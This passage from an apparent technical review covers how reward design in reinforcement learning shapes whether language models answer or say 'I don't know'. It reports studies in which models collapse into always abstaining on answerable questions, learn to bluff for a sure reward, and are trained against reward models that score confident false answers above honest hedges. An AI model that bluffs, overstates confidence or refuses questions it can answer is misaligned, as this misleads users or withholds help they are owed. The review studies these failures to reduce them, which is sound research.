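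A penalty of 1 is not safe on every set of questions, though. When AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge, was released in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Che and colleagues show that a negative score implies the model will initially drift toward abstention if it refuses whenever its confidence is below a sharp cutoff. That assumption fails for models that refuse for other reasons, such as safety policies.

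The average reward rises both when a model learns to abstain selectively and when it stops answering altogether. To tell these apart, a developer has to track how often the model still answers questions it is known to answer correctly. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, a developer tracking this would have seen the collapse by the tenth update.

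## How the better choice changes as the model learns

Training usually raises q, the chance that an attempt is right, because correct attempts get positive advantages. Answering and abstaining have equal expected reward when the penalty for a wrong answer is λ = q/(1 − q), which is 2.3 when q is 0.70, 4 when it is 0.80 and 9 when it is 0.90. A penalty of 3 therefore favors abstaining when q is 0.70 and answering once q reaches 0.80. But the model gets better at answering only by making attempts. If early updates remove nearly all attempts, q stops rising and the reward can no longer reverse the model's preference for abstaining.

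### The race on grade-school math

Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race and provide most of the evidence about it. As in their logic task, described earlier, training with mean-only advantages favors an attempt when qr/b is above 1, where b is the sure payoff and r is the payoff for a successful attempt. For abstention, b corresponds to λ and r to 1 + λ, so the ratio is q(1 + λ)/λ.

The table gives this ratio for the grade-school math runs described earlier, in which q started at 0.701 and the break-even penalty was 2.34.

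| Penalty λ | Starting ratio | Accuracy at which answering breaks even | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1.90 | 0.37 | abstains on 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 1.07 | 0.65 | abstains on 3% |
| 2.9 | 0.94 | 0.75 | answers 94% |
| 9.4 | 0.78 | 0.90 | abstains on at least 99% (two runs) |

The model's choice switches at a ratio somewhere between 0.94 and 0.78. These ratios correspond to a much wider range of penalties, from 2.9 to 9.4, because the ratio never falls below q however large λ gets.

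At a penalty of 2.9, an attempt by the starting model loses 0.175 points on average. At an accuracy of 0.79, it would gain the same amount. At a penalty of 9.4, the initial loss is 2.1 points, twelve times as large, and the accuracy needed for an attempt to gain points is much higher. The two runs at that penalty reached accuracies of 0.80 and 0.77 before attempts disappeared from the training samples, sometime between steps 40 and 80. If accuracy on these problems levels off near 0.8, the highest penalty at which this model would keep attempting them is probably below 4, but no runs tested penalties between 2.9 and 9.4.

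Accuracy on attempts could also rise just because the model skips the hard problems. But the two runs at 0.59 hardly abstained, and their accuracy still rose from 0.71 to 0.79 by step 40 in one run and from 0.73 to 0.79 by step 60 in the other.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found a tipping point near the starting success rate, in a very different task. A small network in a maze earned 1 for reaching a goal, c for retreating to an easily reached safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. The threshold under this reward is c, and the network initially reached the goal about 20% of the time. When c was 0.1, the network stopped retreating, but at every tested value from 0.3 up, it soon always retreated.

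### Paying at random

An experiment has to keep the payoff the same and remove the reward for getting better to show that learning determines which choice the model comes to favor. Bottman and Oblomkov did this on the logic task. When a statement does not follow from the rules, the model can bluff by claiming that it does, which always earns a reward of b, or it can try to prove that the statement does not follow, which earns r only if a checker accepts the proof. The bluff plays the same role in the reward as "I don't know" because it earns b without any check on whether the model could have done better.

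They ran a similar task on code, but not every experiment covers every task:

| | Logic | Code | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payoff | claiming that the statement follows | calling the program correct | "I don't know" |
| Risky attempt | a proof that it does not follow | an input on which the program fails | an answer |
| Questions where the sure response is right | statements that do follow | correct programs | none |
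| Random-pay control | yes | no | no |
| Measured spillover between questions | yes | yes | no |
| Generous-then-cut schedule | yes | no | no |
| Probe of the model's activations | yes | no | no |

In the control, an attempted proof receives a reward of r with probability 0.77, the starting model's success rate, whether or not the proof is valid. The average reward at the start of training is therefore the same as with the checker, but improving the proofs raises it only with the checker. The next table shows how often the trained models still gave the honest verdict on statements that do not follow.

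| Starting ratio | With the checker | With random pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% (two runs) | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68% to 85% (four runs) | 0% to 1% (four runs) |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.0 | 100% | 100% |

All four checked runs at 0.95 first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered. Their success rate on fresh questions rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the runs' later attempts with the starting model's results on the same questions, and they attribute about 11 points of the increase to better proofs and 1 point to easier questions. With random rewards, the success rate stayed near 0.77 as long as attempts were common.

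A run can recover through learning only when the ratio starts just below 1, and even then the outcome depends partly on luck. The two checked runs at 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps. To estimate the chance of recovery, Bottman and Oblomkov simulated training, assuming that proofs improve in proportion to how often the model attempts them, up to a limit. For a harder version of the task at a ratio of 0.92, the simulation gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. They recorded this prediction before those runs finished. None of the three checked runs recovered fully. They ended between 20% and 47%, while all three random-pay runs ended near zero.

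The evidence on abstention is the single run at a penalty of 2.9, in which accuracy rose. This result fits the same account but can't confirm it without a control.

### How other questions move the decision

The ratio leaves out the questions on which the sure response is right. In the logic task, updates on statements that do follow make the model more likely to claim that a statement follows, and this carries over to statements that don't. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, an update favors attempts when

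qr/b > 1 + κ

Here q is an average weighted toward questions that still get both kinds of response, and κ is the push from the other questions relative to the push from the questions at stake. κ depends on how many questions of each kind are still undecided, the difference in payoff, and a coupling s, which is 0 if updates on one kind of question don't affect the decision on the other kind and 1 if they move both equally.

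Measured from gradients before training, s was 1.03 on the logic task and 0.89 and 0.99 for the two code models. So at the start, the decision behaves almost like a single setting shared by all questions. This had two consequences in the training runs.

The first is an early dip. On the logic task, the value of 1 + κ started at about 3.7 and fell quickly as the model settled on the right claim for statements that do follow. In runs with ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, the share of honest verdicts fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered. The dip was much deeper on code, where at a ratio of 1.25 the share of buggy programs that one model reported as buggy fell from 66% to 0% and had recovered to only 39% by step 100. Training that model on buggy programs alone removed the dip. But without correct programs in training, nothing kept the model reporting them as correct, and by step 30 it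 was calling every correct program buggy.

The second is a limit on how large the reward for attempts can be and still help. If it is too large, the push from buggy programs outweighs the push from correct ones. Based on the measured couplings, this happens at a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the two code models still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, those figures fell to 45% and 52%. These results come from single runs, and the effect on the logic task was at most small.

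The grade-school math runs could show neither effect, because every problem had an answer the model might find. But the same algebra applies to abstention when the training set includes questions the model can't answer. Suppose that 80% of questions have q = 0.9, 20% have q = 0, and λ is 4. An attempt gains 0.5 on average on the first kind and loses 4 on the second. If the model abstains equally often on both and the coupling is 1, the total is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.4, so training at first discourages answering even the questions the model gets right 90% of the time. Once the model abstains almost every time on the questions it can't answer, they stop contributing to the total, and training starts to encourage answering the others.

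Recovery again depends on enough attempts surviving. In the smaller model's runs by Che and colleagues, they did not.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B with mean-only advantages on puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth. With a penalty of 10 for wrong answers, abstention on the easier puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300, while abstention on the harder ones stayed above 95%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. The fall in abstention at a penalty of 10 could be due to rising accuracy or to abstention on the harder puzzles levelling off, and the experiment does not separate the two.

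### Paying generously first

Both effects suggest starting with a high payoff for attempts and lowering it later. The high payoff raises q and lets the other questions settle, after which a lower payoff should be enough. Bottman and Oblomkov propose cutting the payoff once qr/b would be above 1 at the new payoff, with q measured on the partly trained model.

They tested this on the two versions of the logic task. On the easier one, they trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0, then cut it to what would have been 0.95 at the original q of 0.77. By then q had risen to 0.866, so the actual ratio was 1.06. The model gave honest verdicts on 89% to 99% of questions at every later evaluation and avoided the deep dip seen in runs trained at 0.95 throughout. When the rewards in the first phase were random instead, q did not rise, and after the cut the rate of honest verdicts fell to 29% before ending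 at 83%.

The harder version gives stronger evidence. Its higher-payoff phase rewarded only valid proofs and raised q from 0.66 to 0.77. In three runs after the payoff was lowered, the model never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%. Three runs that trained at the lower payoff from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%. However, the three successful runs all started from the same partly trained model.

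An analogous schedule for abstention, which is untested, would start with a small λ and raise it only when accuracy on attempts exceeds λ/(1 + λ) for the new value. On the grade-school problems, a developer could start at 0.59, wait for accuracy to reach 0.79, and then raise λ to anything below about 3.8. Raising the penalty to 9.4 would require an accuracy above 0.90.

It also carries a risk that the logic task doesn't have. The model may stop abstaining during the generous phase, and training cannot reinforce abstentions that the model no longer samples. Losing bluffs in that phase is harmless because they aren't wanted later.

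*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset. Before training, about 41% of the model's attempts were right, so with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers it should abstain on an average question. Training with a binary reward raised accuracy to 56%, high enough that answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The model never reached that point when trained with a fixed reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstention surged early in training, and at the smallest batch size the model ended up abstaining on everything.

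Their alternative has two stages. In the first, some questions get a binary reward, and the rest get an abstention reward, which gives credit for abstaining only when none of the sampled answers is correct. In the second, all questions get the abstention reward. The table shows the results for different shares of binary-reward questions in the first stage.

| Binary share | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
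|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| 25% | 42.4% | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 39.3% | 47.0% | 13.7% |
| 100% | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% |

With a fully binary first stage, abstention disappeared and did not return in the second stage. Every mixed first stage gave more correct answers than starting directly with the second-stage reward. Among the mixed first stages, though, a larger binary share led to more abstention by the end of training, ranging from 35.5% to 47.0%. The switch between stages came at a fixed time, so the experiment supports being generous first but does not test the rule for when to stop.

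Never tightening the reward also fails. In one comparison on mathematics problems, Arora and colleagues set the reward for abstaining to a fixed fraction of the model's running success rate. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0. Because the fraction was below 1, answering stayed the better choice on an average problem however much the model improved. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, abstention fell below 0.5% of responses by about step 260. In a 4-billion-parameter model, it rose to about 30%, then collapsed around step 850, and by the end about 57% of responses were wrong.

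### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that always bluffs might have lost the ability to tell which statements follow, or it might still have that ability but no longer act on it. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, when it was 99% accurate on the easier logic task, and applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed.

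Given one statement that follows and one that doesn't, the probe still scored the first higher 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. But the scores of the statements that don't follow had risen, so at its original cutoff the probe now misclassified 55% to 98% of them, in line with the models' answers. The models still contained the information needed to tell the two kinds of statement apart, though the probe can't show whether a collapsed model uses it.

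None of this involved abstention. The probe detects whether a statement follows from the rules, but a model that abstains too much would need to represent whether its own answer is likely to be right. Che and colleagues' forced-answer test showed that such a model can still produce correct answers. They did not test whether it can still distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, which it would need to do to start answering selectively again.

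## When human preferences set the reward for "I don't know"

In the experiments so far, a designer chose the reward for saying "I don't know." In RLHF, that reward instead depends on what the reward model has learned from people's comparisons of responses.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual reward model is a language model with a final layer that outputs one number, the score r(x, y), for a response y to a question x. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which Lambert writes as

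P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average over all collected pairs of

−log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Adding a constant C(x) to the score of every response to question x doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels in the difference between the two scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the data therefore cannot determine C(x). A score of zero has no special meaning, and a reward model might give "I don't know" a 3 on one question and a −5 on another without making abstention any more attractive on the first.

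The incentive to abstain depends only on the gap in reward between abstaining and answering the same question, and raters reveal that gap only when they compare the two. Suppose the data contain many pairs of answers and a few pairs of differently worded abstentions, but no pair of an answer and an abstention. Then adding the same number to the scores of all abstentions leaves the loss unchanged, so the gap depends entirely on how the reward model generalizes. If it has learned that raters like specific and complete responses, it will probably score "I don't know" low.

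Subtracting a group's mean reward removes C(x), but subtracting a batch-wide mean does not. Leaving C(x) in does no harm on average unless the software also divides by response length. In that case, by the earlier formula, a high C(x) pushes the model toward short abstentions for no good reason.

### From raters' preferences to a threshold

Suppose raters prefer a confident answer to an abstention 70% of the time, whether or not the answer is true. The reward gap is then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If an abstention scores 0, every answer scores 0.85, and the expected reward doesn't depend on q. This is worse for honesty than a binary reward, which doesn't push the model away from abstaining on a question it always gets wrong. Although the raters' preference is fairly mild, with β = 0.05 the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of answering by about 23 million.

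Raters who check facts set a more sensible threshold. Say they prefer a correct answer to an abstention 95% of the time (a gap of 2.94) and prefer an error they have noticed to an abstention 30% of the time (a gap of −0.85). The threshold is 0.85/(2.94 + 0.85), or 0.22. But an error that a rater misses looks like a correct answer and wins 95% of the time. If the reward model cannot tell noticed errors from missed ones, it learns the average preference:

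| Errors that raters notice | Wrong answer preferred to abstention | Wrong answer's score (abstention = 0) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | −0.85 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 43% | −0.28 | 0.09 |
| 69% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 62.5% | +0.51 | none: answering always pays |

With these preferences, raters have to notice more than about 69% of errors before an abstention earns more than a wrong answer.

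### What adjusting the scores does

RLHF software usually adjusts the reward model's scores before using them. The table shows how several adjustments affect one example. The reward model scores a correct answer 2, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3, so the threshold is 3/5 before any adjustment.

| Adjustment | Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0.60 |
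| Subtract 1 | 1 | −1 | −4 | 0.60 |
| Subtract 1, divide by 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.60 |
| The same, then clip at ±1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.33 |
| The same, then clip at ±0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid around the abstention's score | −0.13 | −0.69 | −3.05 | 0.81 |
| Log-sigmoid around the correct answer's score | −0.69 | −2.13 | −5.01 | 0.67 |

Centering means subtracting a constant from the reward, such as the score of a reference response to the same question. It doesn't change the difference in expected payoff between abstaining and guessing, so their ranking stays the same.

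Whitening also divides by a standard deviation. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes a version that estimates the mean and standard deviation before PPO starts and then keeps them fixed. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source PPO code normalizes rewards with such fixed statistics and subtracts the KL penalty afterwards. This keeps the ranking and the threshold the same but changes the size of the gap. Dividing by 2 turns a gap of 0.85 into 0.42, which makes the KL penalty twice as strong relative to the raters' preference.

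Other implementations whiten with statistics from the current batch. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) gives code for this, with an option to add the mean back after scaling. Every response in a batch is shifted and scaled by the same amounts, so their ranking and relative gaps don't change. *REINFORCE++* (2025) argues that with 1,024 or more responses in the batch, the mean and standard deviation are nearly constant from one batch to the next. Small minibatches are riskier because they bring back some of the distortion that GRPO's division causes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that normalizing advantages changes the exact direction of the gradient and that statistics from a small minibatch are noisy.

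Clipping cuts off scores beyond a limit δ. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) normalizes rewards before clipping them, and the limits it tried include 0.3. In the example, a limit of 1 reduces the penalty for a wrong answer and lowers the threshold to 0.33. A limit of 0.3 gives abstentions and errors the same score, which turns a ternary reward into a binary one. So clipping can destroy the ranking, the gap and the expected payoffs. A large constant C(x) can also put every response to a question above the limit, leaving the model nothing to learn from. *Secrets of RLHF* recommends loose limits for a different reason: the reward did not track human judgments well enough to identify the best limit.

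Wang, Nagpal and colleagues propose a smooth transformation:

u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response, and subtracting it removes C(x). The logarithm of the probability that a rater prefers the response to the reference is u. When r is far below r_ref, u rises by almost as much as r does, but above r_ref it flattens. If raters prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores at β = 1 multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on u multiplies it by about 1.01.

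This transformation keeps the ranking but changes the gap. With the abstention as the reference, the 70% preference becomes a gap of log(0.7) − log(0.5), or 0.34. The curve bends downward, so it lies above the straight line between any two of its points. A certain payoff therefore gains value relative to a gamble between a higher and a lower one, and the threshold rises. How much it rises depends on the reference. To train for harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variants of "I can't answer that" as the reference, and a reference like this raises the example's threshold from 0.60 to 0.81. To train for helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled responses, and a reference that high leaves the example's threshold near 0.60.

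No transformation that preserves the ranking can help when raters prefer errors to abstentions, as in the 70% example. But adding up several transformed rewards can change the ranking. Suppose a guess beats the reference 60% of the time on both honesty and helpfulness, while an abstention beats it 99% of the time on honesty and 20% on helpfulness. The raw scores add up to 0.81 for the guess and 3.21 for the abstention, but the transformed scores add up to −1.02 and −1.62, so the guess now scores higher. Wang and colleagues intend this effect because they want a response to be good on every property at once, but it puts honest, unhelpful responses at a disadvantage.

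Users also differ in how much they mind a wrong answer. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, sort users into clusters and normalize each reward by the cluster's running mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p. They show that the resulting advantage is

(σ_G/σ_p) · A_GRPO + (μ_G − μ_p)/σ_p

where μ_G and σ_G are the group's own mean and standard deviation. The first term undoes GRPO's division by σ_G, so a harsh penalty for errors would keep its weight within a cluster. The second term is the same for every response in the group, but because their loss also divides by response length, it could favor or discourage short abstentions. Their experiments covered recommendations and written reviews, without any abstention.

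### Reward models that penalize doubt

*Secrets of RLHF* also contains an early example of a reward model penalizing honesty. The paper examines English test pairs on which its reward model disagreed most with the raters. The model gave low scores to responses that admitted to lacking information and high scores to false ones that sounded helpful. In one pair, a user asks for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. The raters preferred a response that asked for more details, but the reward model scored higher one that called kleicha a kind of porridge.

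Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used an open-source reward model to score the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. Read as Bradley–Terry scores, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means that raters would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time. The preference data used to train that reward model show a much milder bias, with hedged text chosen 9% less often than plain text. The scored openings contained no answer, so the gap may differ for full responses. Raters did not favor expressions of certainty over plain statements, so the bias is against doubt rather than toward certainty.

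*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that the use of such phrases varies across domains in the training data. This variation, along with human preferences, could affect how a model expresses uncertainty.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor stated confidence. They made two copies of each response and appended a confidence score of 0 to 3 to one and 7 to 10 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even when raters had rejected the response. They proposed two corrections.

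PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model on extra comparisons. These train it to score a response that raters chose higher when it comes with high confidence, and a response they rejected higher when it comes with low confidence. Both sides of each comparison answer the same question, so C(x), which depends only on the question, cancels.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

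where r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δ is a running average of past scores. This formula has two weaknesses. It is linear in s, so the best report is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the model expects r̂ to exceed Δ. It also compares scores across questions, so on a question with a high C(x) it can reward high confidence in a wrong answer.

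Both methods reduced the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy. For Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA questions directly, the difference was 0.173 with ordinary PPO, 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C, while accuracy stayed at 76% to 77%. But abstention requires telling right answers from wrong ones. A standard measure of this, the AUC, is 0.5 for random confidence and 1 for perfect separation. It was 0.58 with both ordinary PPO and PPO-C, and 0.56 with PPO-M. The corrected models mostly stated lower confidence, without getting better at identifying their errors.

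The bias persists in recent reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. An ideal reward model with knowledge of the subject would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged.

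Their correction averages the reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and subtracts the average over direct ones, which gives a direction that represents hedging. They then remove the component along that direction from the activations before the final layer calculates the score. After the change, the reward models preferred direct answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

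A similar correction for stated confidence (low, medium or high) needed tuning for each model. In one 8-billion-parameter model, removing the whole component raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half of the component left the correlation unchanged. Fein and colleagues tested these corrections only on the reward models' judgments, so it is unknown how a language model trained on the corrected scores would behave. A hedged answer is still an attempt, so a penalty for hedging does not show how the same reward model scores a full abstention.

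### Preference pairs that favor refusing over being wrong

A more direct remedy is to put abstentions into the comparisons. In reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, the intended order is correct answer, refusal, wrong answer. They sample several responses to each question from the model they want to train and build a pair according to how many are correct:

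- If all are correct, a correct answer beats a refusal.
- If some are correct, a correct answer beats a wrong one.
- If none is correct, a refusal beats a wrong answer.

For questions without a reference answer, agreement between the samples determines the preference. An answer is preferred to a refusal if more than half of the samples agree, and the refusal is preferred if fewer than half do. A reward model is trained on ordinary helpfulness data and then on these pairs. The language model is then trained against it using PPO with a KL penalty.

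The pairs rank responses without setting the size of any penalty. Every pair of the third kind has the same winner, so the loss keeps falling as the score gap between refusals and errors grows, and the final gap depends on how long training lasts. Under the first set of rules, no pair includes a refusal on questions the model sometimes gets right, so the score for refusing them comes from generalization. RLKF therefore has an answering threshold that nobody has chosen.

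Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 7B. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, refusals and wrong answers, calculated from their reported metrics. The rule-based run used PPO with rewards of +1, 0 and −1.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no system prompt | 36 / 5 / 59 | 25 / 2 / 74 | 59 / 2 / 39 |
| Original, cautious system prompt | 24 / 45 / 31 | 10 / 54 / 36 | 42 / 21 / 36 |
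| Rule-based reward | 28 / 40 / 32 | 9 / 51 / 40 | not reported |
| RLHF on helpfulness | 27 / 32 / 41 | 17 / 26 / 57 | 52 / 12 / 37 |
| RLKF | 32 / 56 / 12 | 17 / 43 / 40 | 50 / 32 / 18 |

On arithmetic and TriviaQA, RLKF made less than half as many errors as RLHF and gave about as many correct answers. On GSM8K, where the only signal available was agreement between samples, RLKF still made more than twice as many errors as correct answers, so with a penalty of 1 per error, always refusing would have scored higher.

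RLKF also beat the rule-based reward, but it used more information. Its reward model had learned from 10,000 arithmetic questions with known answers, in addition to the 3,000 set aside for training the language model. The comparison therefore does not show that a learned reward is better than a simple rule.

The reward models provide the clearest evidence that training on helpfulness discourages abstention. On GSM8K questions that the language model always got wrong, the reward model trained only on helpfulness scored a refusal above a wrong answer in 27% of pairs. Adding the new pairs to the training data raised this to 65%. But on questions the language model always got right, the reward model scored the answer above a refusal less often, in 71% of pairs instead of 95%.

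*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) instead bases the right time to abstain on whether the supplied legal documents contain the answer, so the labels do not change with the model's ability. It made 3,600 comparisons from 100 questions and six versions of the retrieved documents, and kept 1,220 that had a clear winner. If the documents do not contain the answer, an abstention beats any attempt. If they do, responses are compared first on whether they attempt an answer, and only then on faithfulness, correctness and completeness. A wrong answer therefore beats an abstention whenever the documents contain the right answer. A model that often misreads documents would learn to guess on those questions.

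## Rewards that credit abstention, fixed or adjusted to difficulty

With a verifiable reward, the designer sets the answering threshold by choosing the rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. The simplest methods use the same three rewards for every question. Newer methods adjust the reward for abstaining according to how often the model gets the question right.

### The same payoffs for every question

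In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at a 0.5 chance of being correct. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with standard GRPO, which divides by both the standard deviation of the rewards and the response length, and used a KL coefficient of 0.001. The questions came from CRAG, a factual benchmark that includes web pages collected for each question. The prompt told the model to write "I don't know" if it was unsure, so the samples contained some abstentions from the start.

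For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The table shows the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers for Llama on CRAG.

| | With web pages | Without web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 / 7.7 / 43.5 | 40.1 / 15.4 / 44.5 |
| Binary reward | 60.3 / 0.2 / 39.5 | 42.8 / 0.0 / 57.2 |
| Ternary reward | 56.6 / 24.0 / 19.4 | 38.7 / 45.0 / 16.3 |

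The binary reward gave the highest accuracy and eliminated abstention. With web pages, the ternary model gave 3.7 points fewer correct answers than the binary model and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. If the two models know roughly the same things, about 16% of the answers the ternary model withheld would have been correct. That is far below the threshold, so withholding them was the better choice on average.

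Wei and colleagues then changed only the payoff for abstaining.

| Payoff for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Raising the payoff for abstaining from 0 to +0.5 reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and errors by 3.6 points, so about 63% of the newly withheld answers would have been right. This fits the theory, since a model that moves its threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 should withhold the answers whose q lies between those values. When the payoff rose from −0.5 to 0, only 13% of the newly withheld answers would have been right, so the model trained at −0.5 was still making guesses that even a threshold of 0.25 rules out. Dividing by the standard deviation did not erase the effect of the payoffs here, presumably because the model attempted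 most questions and many groups contained all three outcomes.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a payoff of zero for abstaining gives the best balance. But they score the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which also gives zero for an abstention. If each abstention is worth half a point instead, the model trained with a payoff of +0.5 scores higher than the one trained with zero, 51.6 points to 49.2.

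The reward also depends on the checker. When a rule-based checker replaced the language model that judged the answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. Simple rules probably reject many correct answers because of their wording. If a checker rejects a share f of correct answers, the reward favors answering only when q(1 − f), rather than q, exceeds the threshold. A model that is right 70% of the time but has 40% of its correct answers rejected gets credit for only 42% of its attempts, so it learns to abstain if the threshold is higher than that.

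In one variant, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each question before training and labeled the question unknown if none was correct. During training, they gave +1 for abstaining on these questions and −1 for any answer. Combined with the ternary reward, this raised errors from 19.4% to 21.9% and slightly lowered accuracy. They attribute the result to the labels staying fixed while the model learned.

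### Raising the threshold above the model's accuracy

Mohamadi and colleagues, whose puzzle experiments with mean-only advantages appeared earlier, call the ternary reward Reinforced Hesitation. They trained models with different penalties for wrong answers. With no penalty, about 15% of the model's responses were wrong and it almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones. A penalty of 10 brought errors below 1%. When they scored every model under every penalty, the best model was usually one trained at or near the penalty used for scoring.

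Responses that broke the required format or ran past 4,096 tokens lost λ/2 on top of the penalty λ for a wrong answer, which may have contributed to the total abstention seen earlier at λ = 20. Suppose the model solves a puzzle whenever it finishes, but a share f of its attempts run too long. An attempt then earns (1 − f) − 1.5λf on average, which is positive only if f is below 1/(1 + 1.5λ), or 3.2% at λ = 20. A model that runs too long in one attempt out of 25 would therefore earn more by abstaining on a puzzle it otherwise always solves, as long as its abstentions stay short.

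In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models with GRPO on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

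| Payoff for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 0 / 51 | 61 / 0 / 39 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 7 / 46 | 60 / 7 / 33 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 78 / 6 | 56 / 16 / 27 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 48 / 41 / 10 |

At a payoff of −0.5, neither model ever abstained. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, which meets the threshold. The models differed at the higher payoffs, and their accuracy before training explains much of the difference. Granite was right on 46.8% of questions, so at a threshold of 0.5 answering everything earned less than always abstaining, and at 0.65 it stopped answering. Qwen was right on 67.5%, above the highest threshold, and it kept answering most questions. This pattern matches the first of Che and colleagues' conditions for collapse. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could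 be off by up to 10 points, but the gap between 41% and 100% abstention is much larger.

On MATH, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained on 0.03% of questions before training, so reinforcement learning had too few abstentions to learn from. After training with a payoff of −0.25, it answered 66% correctly and 34% wrongly, and never abstained. To fix this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. Random labels get a model to abstain but don't teach it which questions to abstain on. After reinforcement learning with a payoff of −0.5, the model answered 35% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 39%. It made fewer errors, but its accuracy on attempted questions was 57%, compared with 66% without the fine-tuning.

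Fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know" only on questions it had got wrong did worse, with 21% correct and 34% wrong, though it should have worked better. The researchers think the fine-tuning data contained too many abstentions for the model to recover from.

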